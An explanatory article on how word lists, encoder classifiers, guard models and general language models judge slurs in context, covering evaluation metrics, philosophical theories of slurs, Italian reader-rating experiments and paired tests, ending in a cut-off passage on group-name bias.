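# How content classifiers and language models represent harmful language in context

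## What it means for harm to lie in the words or in the context

A content classifier is a model that gives a text a harm score or a label such as "hateful" or "safe". Social media platforms use classifiers to hide posts or send them to human reviewers, and AI companies use them to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. The large language models that power these chatbots are increasingly used to classify text too. Offensive words appear in insults, court reports, jokes between friends and complaints about insults, and these systems differ in how much the surrounding text changes the result.

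The sentence "[Slur]s should be thrown out of this town" contains a slur, a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a group, and it can appear in different contexts. One man posts it under a story about his neighbours and means it. A woman replies, "It is not true that [slur]s should be thrown out of this town." The local newspaper prints the sentence as a quotation from a councillor. A member of the group messages it to a friend who is also a member, as a joke at the councillor's expense. Someone else pastes it, without comment, into the middle of a forty-page report on the town's drains.

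The man's post is an attack however it is read, but people can reasonably disagree about the other examples. The woman rejects the man's proposal but still uses the slur in her own voice, which some readers will find offensive. A word's offensiveness can persist in a denial, a question or a report of speech, and linguists call this projection. The newspaper mentions the slur, meaning that it talks about a word someone else used. The joke may be reclaimed use, in which members of the targeted group use a slur to express pride, solidarity or affection. The drainage report doesn't change what the sentence means and only makes the sentence harder to find.

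### Two poles and the positions between them

At one extreme, the words alone determine whether a text is harmful, so any text containing the slur counts as harmful and all five cases get the same verdict. At the other extreme, the verdict also depends on whatever affects how people take the words, including the rest of the text, the speaker, the audience and the purpose.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, write the usual approach to detection as y = f(x), where x is an isolated text, y is a toxicity label or score, and f is the model that maps x to y. They object that the same string can work as abuse, as quotation or as a sign of belonging, depending on who says it to whom. Their objection holds for context outside the text, but not for context within it. If x is the woman's whole reply, it includes the words "It is not true that",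 and a good enough f can use them without outside information. But no f of this form can distinguish the man's post from the joke, because the two strings are identical.

Adding context as a second input gives y = f(x, C), where C might hold the earlier messages in a thread or facts about the speaker. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give an example of how earlier text can change the way a sentence reads: "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence on its own reads as a call for murder. They also count the application and the culture and history of the system's users as context. Wording that suits a summary of a news article, for example, may be out of place in a customer-service chat.

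Berezin and colleagues want to do more than add context as a second input. They treat toxicity as a property of an event made up of an act, a context and an audience. The event is toxic when the audience perceives a breach of its own norms and suffers stress as a result. They accept that a hostile, profane message in Chinese then scores low if the recipient can't read Chinese. Their position paper defines these quantities but doesn't measure them, and the definition is awkward to apply when moderation happens before anyone has read the message. They say existing classifiers can still estimate the perceived breach of norms, as long as someone states which context the estimate assumes. To someone testing a system from outside, f(x, C) and the event view look much alike, because in both the verdict changes with the context. They differ on whether human labels should record a property of the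 text or its effect on an actual audience.

Most written rules treat harm as lying partly in the words and partly in the context. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs but allows people to repeat them to condemn or report them, or to use them self-referentially or in an empowering way. According to Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies* page, the company allows such speech where the speaker's intention is clear and may remove it where the intention is unclear. A slur is therefore presumed harmful unless the speaker shows otherwise. The newspaper does this easily, but the friends sharing the joke may not, since friends seldom spell out their intentions to each other.

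OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents the company's free classification service, places harm in the words for some categories and in the context for others. The violence category covers content that "depicts" death, violence or injury, so it includes a sober account of a stabbing, whatever the account's purpose. The hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" hate, which a sober account of a hateful speech doesn't necessarily do.

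### Framing and dilution

The quotation marks in the newspaper and the drains in the report are both surrounding text, but they call for different treatment. A frame is surrounding text that changes what the offensive words are doing, such as a denial, a quotation or a condemnation. Dilution surrounds offensive text with unrelated harmless text that leaves its meaning as it was. A system that handles context well should let a frame move its verdict, at least sometimes, and should still find the diluted sentence. (A score meant to describe a document as a whole may fairly drop under dilution. A search for abuse inside the document may not.)

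Some engineering choices help a classifier detect harm in the words but make it worse at detecting harm that depends on context. Classifiers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many accept only a few hundred at a time. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which measures toxicity in peer reviews, splits longer texts into windows of 510 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the start of the last. The classifier scores each window separately, and the review receives the highest score. Suppose a 1,000-token text yields three windows with scores of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. Its score of 0.95 would get it flagged at any ordinary threshold. Averaging the windows would give 0.33, and the classifier would miss the abuse.

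Taking the maximum score across windows protects against dilution, but it doesn't help when a frame is far from the words it governs. If a text opens with "Our staff received the following messages" and the abusive message comes 900 tokens later, the window containing the abuse does not include the opening. Long texts also give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per window, fifty independent windows would produce at least one 64% of the time. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the risk would still rise with length.

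Cutting text off takes less compute but loses more information. The seven classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) score only the first 256 tokens of a comment, without the comment it replies to, so their scores are unaffected by a frame in the parent comment or an insult at token 300.

### How four kinds of system reach a verdict

The simplest system is a word list, which flags any text that contains a banned term, regardless of the rest of the text. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators of independent social networks, contrasts "you are a [slur]" with a sentence in which someone recounts being called one in the street. A word list that includes the slur flags both sentences.

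Some lists match strings of letters even inside longer words, ignoring word boundaries as well as context. In *Detected racial slurs inside legit words*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes pasting in a Hungarian text and getting a warning about a possible breach of the content policy. The user deleted text until only "kikerülhet", a word to do with avoiding something, was left, then deleted letters until only a string that spells an English slur remained, which still triggered the warning. This is one user's account of one word, and a learned classifier that splits unfamiliar words into pieces could produce the same behaviour, so the post does not prove that OpenAI was using a word list. It does show the extreme case of word matching, where the system flags a slur that no speaker of Hungarian would find in the word. Engineers call such errors the Scunthorpe problem, after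 an English town whose name contains an obscenity. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* cites a 2020 Guardian report that Twitter's anti-pornography filter had kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off the list of trending topics.

Matching whole words only would cure both of those cases. It would not help with the pair from IFTAS.

An encoder classifier replaces the list with a trained network. It splits the text into tokens and computes activations, the numbers inside the model, for each token based on all the others. A last step turns these into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses a threshold of 0.6 for Detoxify, a widely used open classifier. *ModelCitizens* (2025) uses 0.7 for Perspective API, a scoring service that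 its makers have deprecated. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Because each token affects the others, a classifier of this kind can in principle lower its score when a text includes "It is not true that". Whether it does depends on its training examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the written policy and has to infer it from texts that people have already labelled. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive examples, the classifier learns to treat the name alone as a sign of abuse. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges this bias in the company's own classifier. The remedy included 69,000 artificial sentences built from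 templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a real group or an object such as a black blanket. In an earlier version of the classifier, these sentences raised a summary measure of precision for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, still far below the maximum of 1.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge text against a list of harm categories or a written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how one works. The developer writes a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, and puts it in the system message, the slot for standing instructions. The text to judge goes in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label, which can be just a 0 or 1, or can come with the rule number and a short justification. To exempt quotations, the developer can add a sentence to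 the policy without retraining the model.

Other guard models skip some of these steps. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes four moderation systems, three of them open guard models. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy in its prompt and compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No", with a threshold of 0.5. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 returns a label of safe or unsafe and one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers three yes-or-no questions about a request to a chatbot and the reply, but does not name a category.

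Encoder classifiers have become hard to separate from language models. GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) is a small encoder whose input includes the definitions of its labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a language model that takes a safety question in ordinary words and returns a single score. The model in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) is also derived from a language model, but it learned its policy in training and takes no policy prompt.

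Operators also use these systems in sequence. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run. In some domains it therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and gives the policy-reading model only the content that the classifier flags. The second model can clear a quotation that was wrongly flagged, but it never sees an insult that the classifier missed.

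The fourth kind of system is a general language model, which has no built-in harm score but can be prompted for a verdict. *ModelCitizens* uses a prompt with separate slots for a context, a statement and a reply, and the model has to answer YES or NO to whether the statement is harmful in that context. For comparison, *ModelCitizens* also ran Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service on the three parts joined into one text. A classifier given the joined text has no indication of which part to judge, so an offensive context could raise the score of a harmless statement.

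More often, users don't ask a general model whether a text is harmful. A user might ask it to translate the councillor's remark, and the model translates it, softens it or refuses. Researchers then have to infer from the response whether the model judged the remark harmful, and a refusal can have several causes.

### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose human annotators read 100 posts and judge 20 harmful and 80 harmless. A system flags 30 posts, 15 from each group.

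| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are harmful | 15 / 30 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of harmful posts that the system flags | 15 / 20 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless posts that the system flags | 15 / 80 = 0.19 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47 |

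Kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The system and the annotators agree on 15 harmful posts and 65 harmless ones, so observed agreement is 0.80. The system flags 30% of posts and the annotators flag 20%. If their judgments were unrelated, both would label a post harmful 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2) and harmless 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

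Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. With the same recall and false positive rate, the system would catch 75 of the 100 harmful posts in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 1,856 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 50% to about 4%.

F1 depends on which class counts as the target. Chance and Chang tested systems on 300 posts containing slurs, about 59% of which community annotators had judged to be reclaimed use, and computed F1 with "reclaimed" as the target. WildGuard had an accuracy of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.00 because it almost never gave an answer that counted as "reclaimed". WildGuard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, which these posts were not, so its zero is partly due to how the study translated its answers. On the same posts, a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74, but a kappa of 0.

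Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a word list, an encoder classifier and three guard models on the same test sentences. Some were harmless look-alikes of hate speech, such as denials of hateful claims, replies that quote hate in order to oppose it, and reclaimed slurs. Others were implicit hate, with no slur, profanity or open insult. These are the English results:

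| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Encoder classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The left-hand column is the false positive rate, which is high when a system over-flags, or marks harmless text as harmful. The right-hand column is 1 minus recall. PolyGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, over-flags more than the word list does, so sophistication is a poor guide to whether each of the four kinds of system relies more on words or on context.

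PolyGuard can still tell the two sets apart despite its high false positive rate. Sabadin and colleagues also report AUC, which measures how often a system scores a randomly chosen hateful case above a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance. PolyGuard's AUC is 0.87, the best of the five, against 0.52 for the encoder classifier. Much of its over-flagging therefore seems to come from where its threshold is set. These results call for caution because developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots, and the study's three authors all have ties to a company that sells a rival approach to detection.

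### Output, representation and the right decision

Researchers use probes to examine what a model computes before it produces an output such as a score or a refusal. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to test what information these contain. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a probe gave the word "weapon" a harmfulness score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening knives "and other cooking weapons" before a competition. Either the activations at that word contained an association with harm or the probe had learned a crude rule, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. We also cannot conclude from it that the model would have refused to discuss the chef.

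A system's outputs and activations can't settle what it ought to decide. OpenAI's moderation guide includes a still from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. The score is correct by the category's definition, but a cinema would still want to show the picture on its website. The guide also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and it tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Similarly, if a classifier flags the newspaper's report of the councillor's remark as hate, the model may have missed the quotation marks, or the people who labelled its training data may have counted every printed slur as hateful. Or the model may have given the report a middling score, and the newspaper may have set its website's threshold too low.

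## Theories of slurs and experiments on human readers

Philosophers of language have argued for about twenty years over why a reply like the woman's can offend even though it rejects the man's proposal. Their explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a writer denies, reports or quotes a sentence containing a slur. A few researchers, most of them in Italy, have tested these predictions by asking people to rate such sentences.

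In "Mary is not Italian", the negation cancels what "Italian" would otherwise attribute to Mary. A slur's derogatory force survives negation, which is called projection. To show this without printing real slurs, Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, use "mudblood", a slur in the Harry Potter novels for wizards with non-magical parents, who are neutrally called "muggle-born". "Hermione is not a mudblood" denies something about Hermione's parents but still sounds like something said by a person who despises muggle-borns, and so does "Is Hermione a mudblood?" The derogatory force can even survive in "'Mudblood' has eight letters", where the writer only mentions the word. Theorists usually assume that quotation blocks the kinds of meaning that survive negation, so Beaver and Stanley, in *Raising hell*, call slurs "hyper-projective".

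### Offence as something the word conveys

The simplest account treats contempt as part of a slur's meaning. Christopher Hom and Robert May argue that "mudblood" means roughly "muggle-born and despicable because of it". Nobody is despicable for having non-magical parents, so the word applies to nobody, and "Hermione is not a mudblood" is a true sentence that derogates no one. A speaker who says "If Hermione is a mudblood, she'll fail" supposes the contemptuous claim without asserting it. A speaker who says "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood" attributes the contempt to Draco.

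Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, gives a reason to want an account on which a slur differs in meaning from its neutral counterpart. If the two meant the same, "All muggle-borns are mudbloods" would be necessarily true, and the bigot would know a truth that the anti-racist wrongly denies.

If negation cancels the contempt, Hom has to explain why a denial still offends. He argues that hearers can't understand even a denial without sorting people by a vile category, and that the speaker implies this is a fair way to sort them. Negation undoes neither effect. The same explanation covers conditionals and reports, but not the sentence about eight letters, which doesn't sort anyone. For that sentence he appeals to "linguistic ventriloquism", in which a speaker says a slur under some deniable cover to trigger its offence. Bigotry is common enough that hearers suspect this even when the speaker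 is innocent. With these additions the account allows for offence in every context, so it is hard to test by asking people what offends them. Cepollaro and Thommen (2019), in *What's wrong with truth-conditional accounts of slurs*, use linguistic evidence to argue that we should discard the version Hom developed with May.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Both "John has quit smoking" and "John has not quit smoking" take it for granted that he used to smoke. Philippe Schlenker and others suggest that a slur takes it for granted that the group it targets is despicable, which explains why the contempt survives negation and questions. But verbs such as "say" normally block presuppositions, which is why "Mary said that John quit smoking, but he never smoked" is coherent. On this account, someone who reports another person's slur should therefore escape blame.

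Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, identifies a problem with this account using another context that blocks presuppositions. "If John used to smoke, then he quit" doesn't commit the speaker to John's ever having smoked, because the "if" clause supplies the assumption. By the same reasoning, "If muggle-borns are inferior on account of being muggle-borns, then Hermione is a mudblood" should be inoffensive, but it isn't. Schlenker amends the account by attributing the contempt to a perspective that is usually the speaker's but can shift to someone else's. This helps explain reports, though the account then makes no firm prediction about any particular report, and it does little to explain why Lepore's conditional is offensive.

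Other philosophers, such as Christopher Potts and Timothy Williamson, treat the contempt in a slur as a conventional implicature, a side comment that a word carries by convention. "John is tall but fast" suggests a contrast between height and speed but asserts only that he is both. Such side comments express the speaker's own attitude even when the word is embedded in almost any larger sentence, so on this view a person who reports someone else's slur normally expresses contempt too. Potts allows exceptions where intonation or quotation marks show that the attitude is someone else's.

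Stojnić and Lepore object that nobody can coherently take back a conventional implicature. "John is tall but fast, and there's no contrast between height and speed" makes no sense, whereas "Mudbloods have no negative features due to being muggle-born" makes sense and still offends. They raise this objection against every account that gives slurs a contemptuous content. Hom replies that people can use a word competently without knowing its full meaning, just as they can use "water" without knowing any chemistry. The intuition behind the objection is also questionable, since Tenchini (2021), in *Words in Motion*, finds that something does go wrong when a speaker applies a slur to someone and adds "but I have no prejudice".

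On another account, a speaker who uses a slur performs two speech acts at once. Elisabeth Camp defends one version of this account, and Tenchini and Aldo Frigerio have developed another. When Draco says "Hermione is a mudblood", he classifies her as muggle-born and expresses contempt for muggle-borns. Adding "not" or "if" to the sentence affects only the classification. Someone who repeats the slur when reporting the remark also expresses contempt, unless the context makes it clear that the words are someone else's, which quotation marks do fairly well.

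Stojnić and Lepore argue against Camp that slurs call to mind far more than an attitude, including who coined the word, who held power over whom, and how the word sounds. They say a theory that leaves these out can't fully explain why slurs offend, while one that builds them all into the meaning turns every argument about how bad a word is into an argument about what it means. In *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, Jeshion (2025) replies that this objection assumes one mechanism must explain everything. In her theory, a slur expresses contempt by convention, while stereotypes, the history of oppression and the taboo on the word add to the offence. Her reply seems right to us, though she concedes that theorists can't add mechanisms "willy-nilly" and leaves the rules for adding them largely to be worked out.

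### Offence from the choice, the taboo or the sound

Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* starts from the fact that speakers can nearly always use another word instead of a slur. If everyone in a community knows that "mudblood" is associated with contempt and "muggle-born" isn't, a speaker who freely picks "mudblood" signals contempt, whatever the rest of the sentence means. The slur therefore still offends inside a negation or a conditional, because the speaker still chose to use it.

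Reports are less clear-cut, because hearers may not know who chose the word. If I tell you that Bob said he'll fire all the [slur]s, the word may be Bob's or mine. I could have made it clear that the word was Bob's by saying that he'll fire all the women, "calling them '[slur]s'", so you have some reason to suspect me. An accurate direct quotation signals little about the speaker, who has to repeat the original word. It still causes some offence when the speaker could easily have said "the c-word" instead.

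If a language has only one word for a group, and that word is contemptuous, speakers have no alternative to it. Using the word then can't signal anything by contrast, yet it might well offend. Bolinger replies that if everyone in the community despises the group, hearers can infer contempt from the speaker's membership. If the word is built from insulting parts, its literal meaning is contemptuous. And if some speakers don't share the contempt, they tend to coin a politer word, which restores the contrast.

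Purpose also matters in Bolinger's account. A film-maker's choice to use a slur counts as forced if the film needs the slur and has aims good enough to justify it. *42*, about the baseball player Jackie Robinson, drew little complaint for its 46 uses of the n-word, 30 of them in a scene that re-enacts a rival manager's heckling. *Django Unchained* has 110 uses, which many critics thought flippant. Bolinger admits that the films differ in many other ways, and because they were picked after the event, they illustrate her account but don't test it.

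Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because people have forbidden them. Anyone who utters one breaks the ban, whether in an assertion, a denial, a report or a quotation. Lepore now argues against this view. Communities have banned the names of God and the devil, and the Russian Empire banned Ukrainian and Polish, without turning any of these into slurs. It also seems more natural to say that people ban slurs because slurs offend than the reverse. Bolinger suggests defending the 2013 view by saying that someone who breaks the taboo on a slur shows disregard for the wishes of the people it targets, which would at least distinguish slurs from the name of the devil.

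Stojnić and Lepore now attribute a slur's sting to its sound and spelling, which they call its articulations. These trigger an open-ended set of bad associations, which make up the sting. Their main evidence comes from words that merely sound like slurs. In 2020 a University of Southern California professor, lecturing on filler words in different languages, said a Mandarin one that sounds like the n-word. Some of his students said it caused them pain, though nobody had used or mentioned a slur. Conversely, "mudbl**d" is milder than the same word spelled in full. Chinese writers also once wrote the names of some peoples with a character component meaning "beast", which made the written names insulting without changing their pronunciation.

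Hom gives counterexamples in both directions. Some racists have used "Monday" as a code for the n-word, which it doesn't resemble. "Chin" and "sink" resemble a slur for Chinese people and bother nobody. Stojnić and Lepore can answer that associations depend on history and on the listener, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against their view. Other contributors to the same symposium, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2025), want to keep the word itself in the explanation. Louise Antony argues that an account based on words better explains how people learn, mishear and reclaim slurs. Matthew Stone's account combines prohibitions, associations with words and connections between concepts.

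### What each account predicts

The table presents each account without the revisions its defenders have made. Each entry shows what the account predicts will happen to the derogation or offence that comes from the current speaker.

| Source of the offence | Negation | Conditional | Indirect report | Direct quotation | Reclaimed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word's meaning | Disappears | Disappears | Belongs to the original speaker | Disappears | Remains, unless the meaning changes |
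| Presupposition | Remains | Remains, unless the "if" clause supplies it | Blocked | Blocked | Remains, unless the speakers clearly reject it |
| Conventional implicature | Remains | Remains | Remains, normally with the reporter | Blocked | Remains, unless the convention changes |
| Second speech act | Remains | Remains | Usually remains, but can shift | Belongs to the original speaker | Disappears if the speaker performs a friendly act instead |
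| Choice of word | Remains | Remains | Remains if the reporter may have chosen the word | Mostly disappears | Fades as friendly uses spread |
| Prohibition | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears only if the ban exempts the group |
| Sound and spelling | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Varies with pronunciation and listener |

Most of these accounts have trouble explaining reclaimed use, because the same word, with the same history, has a different effect when insiders use it. Hom doesn't think the word's meaning has to change. On this account, when a speaker applies a slur to herself and her friends, hearers look for an explanation other than self-hatred or a bad joke, and they take the use as protest. When an outsider uses the word, bigotry is a likelier explanation. Bolinger explains the same difference by what a word signals when different people choose it. Stojnić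 and Lepore point out that insiders often pronounce or spell the reclaimed word differently.

### Ratings from human readers

Carrus and Panzeri (2016), in *Slurs and Negation*, gave questionnaires to 132 Italian undergraduates. The students first rated 32 words on their own, from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 7 ("extremely offensive"). The list had eight slurs, their eight neutral counterparts, eight ordinary insults such as "idiot", and eight harmless words such as "student". Then they imagined overhearing a stranger say a sentence such as "Lino is not a [slur]" and rated how offensive the speaker had been. These are the average ratings:

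| Where the word appears | Slurs | Ordinary insults |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| In an "if" clause | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In an indirect report | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| Under negation | 3.05 | 2.19 |

Questions and conditionals barely changed how offensive the slurs were. Reports made them less offensive, and negation reduced the offence further. Carrus and Panzeri describe the offensiveness of negated slurs as almost nullified. This overstates their result, because negated slurs still scored 3.05, well above the 1.73 for neutral counterparts presented on their own. The drop still surprised them, because most theorists had expected slurs to be as offensive under negation as in questions.

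The researchers suspected that some students had heard the denial as an objection to the word, as in "He's not a [slur], he's gay." Linguists call this metalinguistic negation. To test this, they gave another 100 students negated sentences to complete. After a slur, 33% of the completions objected to the word or otherwise did not deny that the person belonged to the group. The figure was 49% for a slur against Chinese people and 22% for one against southern Italians. This makes the explanation plausible, but these students were not the ones who had done the rating, and their instructions had included a model answer of the same type ("It is not raining in Milan, it is pouring down"). Two-thirds of the completions were also not of this type, so objections to the word may not account for the whole fall.

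Another weakness of the study is that the students never rated a plain "Lino is a [slur]". *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) tested such sentences, again in Italian and on a seven-point scale. Slurs scored lower in these sentences than on their own, while insults scored higher. Part of the fall from 4.61 to 3.05 might therefore come simply from putting the slur in a sentence. The gap between a question and a denial is safer evidence, since both are sentences about a named person.

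Reported speech has been studied the most. Cepollaro and colleagues compared a character who says "X is a P" with a character who says that someone else said it, where P was a slur, a neutral label or an insult. Slurs and insults were rated less offensive when reported, but still offensive. In *That's what he said*, an earlier conference abstract on the same experiments, Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio (2018) explain that if slurs offend because they are forbidden, the reporter breaks the ban just as the original speaker did, so the rating shouldn't fall.

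In a later experiment, reported in *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024), readers rated the offensiveness of a plain statement and three ways of reporting it: a direct quotation (X said: "Y is an S"), a mixed quotation (X said that Y is "an S") and an indirect report (X said that Y is an S). Readers found all three reports less offensive than the plain statement, but still offensive. The indirect report was more offensive than the direct quotation for slurs, but not for ordinary insults. The researchers hypothesize that speakers use quotation marks to dissociate themselves from the slur.

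This result fits Bolinger's account well, because quotation marks show whose word it was. Sound and spelling alone explain it less easily, since the slur is the same in both versions. But the result doesn't refute Stojnić and Lepore, who say that whether the sting turns into offence depends on the circumstances and the speaker's intentions. They cite the 2019 experiments as evidence that slurs still sting in quotation, while Cepollaro and colleagues use them against the prohibition account. Both uses are justified, because quotation reduced the offence but didn't eliminate it.

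A middling average rating for a reported slur may hide disagreement among readers. Tenchini describes a questionnaire in which 121 Italian undergraduates judged one slur for gay men. When Ann called Paul the slur, 84% found her offensive or very offensive towards him. When John reported that Ann had said it, 34% found John offensive or very offensive, 33% found him moderately or not very offensive, and 33% didn't find him offensive at all. Comparing the two speakers, 66% thought Ann was more offensive, 4% thought John was, 29% called both offensive and 1% called neither offensive. We put less weight on this questionnaire than on the experiments above because a student prepared it for an undergraduate thesis and it asked about offence to Paul, not to gay men in general.

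In these studies, embedding a slur in a larger sentence never removed the offence, though some embeddings reduced it. This counts against the plain form of the meaning account, which treats someone who reports another person's slur as blameless, and against the prohibition account, which holds them fully to blame. The presupposition account can explain the lower ratings for reports but not the offence that remains in direct quotations. A theory that combines several mechanisms, such as Jeshion's, is easiest to reconcile with these results, but it also rules out the fewest possible results.

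Slurs turned out to differ from ordinary insults less neatly than the theories suggest. Many philosophers treat projection as a peculiarity of slurs, but in Carrus and Panzeri's study insults survived questions, conditionals and reports too. Bolinger had expected as much, because she explains slurs and rude words in the same way. The clearest differences are these:

- On their own, slurs were worse than insults for Cepollaro and colleagues, while Carrus and Panzeri found no significant difference. The latter's list included fairly mild slurs, such as one for Germans.
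- Applied to a named person, insults were worse than slurs. Cepollaro and colleagues suggest that a slur also gives information about the person, whereas an insult only evaluates.
- Negation took 2.55 points off the rating for insults and 1.56 off the rating for slurs. "Leo is not an idiot" is almost kind to Leo, while the same sentence with a slur still has a group to offend.

All of these results come from Italian speakers, and the participants tested by Carrus and Panzeri and by Tenchini were all students. Carrus and Panzeri presented their sentences without a surrounding story, and they acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a student had imagined a friendly or ironic speaker. None of the experiments tested reclaimed use, so they leave the predictions in the last column of the table untested.

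### What the ratings can tell us about machines

Human readers fall between the two extremes. They rated a slur as less offensive in a denial or a report than in a question, but still somewhat offensive, so it would be odd to hold a machine to either extreme. A classifier that scores a reported slur somewhat lower than a direct attack isn't mishandling reports. Giving both the same score would leave out a difference that people notice, while scoring the report near zero would leave out the offence that remains.

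The order of the ratings is more useful for this comparison than the numbers. An average of 3.83 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular harm score, but we can check whether a system scores a plain statement above an indirect report, an indirect report above a direct quotation, and a question above a denial. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 to the statement, 0.75 to the indirect report and 0.65 to the quotation. This order matches the human one, but the classifier would flag all three with a threshold of 0.6 and only the statement with a threshold of 0.8. In a test that records only the flags, the same model would therefore appear insensitive to context at the lower threshold and sensitive to it at the higher one.

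The comparison also depends on what the system is supposed to detect. The students rated how offensive a speaker or an utterance was. OpenAI's hate category is narrower, so a good classifier's score for it should drop more on a quotation than the students' ratings did.

These theories and experiments don't determine what a platform should remove. Bolinger distinguishes the offence people actually take, the offence it is reasonable for them to take given what they know, and the offence an utterance deserves. If a foreigner uses a slur without knowing what it means, hearers may reasonably take offence that the speaker didn't deserve. Ratings are evidence about the offence people actually take. Stojnić and Lepore likewise treat whether a particular use of a slur is wrong as a separate question, since a teacher or an artist may have good reason to use its sting.

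A dispute over a dictionary shows how different the questions can be. In 1998 Delphine Abraham objected to Merriam-Webster's entry for the n-word, which first defined it as "a black person" and then noted that people usually took it to be offensive. As Bolinger recounts, she wanted a definition that called the word derogatory and didn't ask the publisher to drop it. Someone moderating the newspaper's report of the councillor's remark faces a similar decision. Some readers, perhaps including members of the group the slur targets, will find it painful to see in print, but those members may also have the most use for a record of what he said.

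## Tests that keep the offensive words and change the sentence around them

Suppose a classifier gives the newspaper's report of the councillor's remark a score of 0.70. That score may come from the slur or from the topic, since an article about a councillor insulting a minority is unpleasant whatever word he used. Because one score isn't enough to distinguish these causes, researchers use paired tests, which change either the offensive word or the sentence around it and keep the other fixed.

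### Comparing two gaps

The full version of the test needs four scores. The tester picks a slur and its neutral counterpart, meaning a non-derogatory word for the same group, and scores each one alone. The tester then puts both words into the same frame, such as 'The councillor apologised for writing "___" in an email', and scores them again. Subtracting the neutral word's score from the slur's gives one gap for the words alone and another for the framed words. The systems and scores in this table are invented:

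| Invented system | Slur alone | Neutral word alone | Gap alone | Slur in frame | Neutral word in frame | Gap in frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the word | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reacts to the frame | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Reacts to both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In the first system, the apology doesn't change the scores. In the second, it raises both scores by the same amount, perhaps because apologies often appeared near abuse in the training data. In the third, the slur still raises the score, but by much less when someone is apologising for it.

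The neutral word helps show whether the frame lowers the slur's score in particular or lowers every score. A hypothetical fourth system gives the slur 0.90 alone and 0.70 in the frame, and the neutral word 0.40 alone and 0.20 in the frame. The gap is 0.50 both times, so the slur's lower score is not evidence that the system recognised the apology. The frame has lowered every score, as a few polite words might.

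Gaps between scores are harder to interpret near the ends of the scale, where a small change in score can mean a large change in the odds. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95, for example, cuts the odds of "harmful" from 99:1 to 19:1. Most published tests report only whether a text was flagged, which avoids this problem, and most fill in only part of the grid. The earliest tests changed the name of the group and kept the rest of the sentence.

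### The same sentence about different groups

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score because "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

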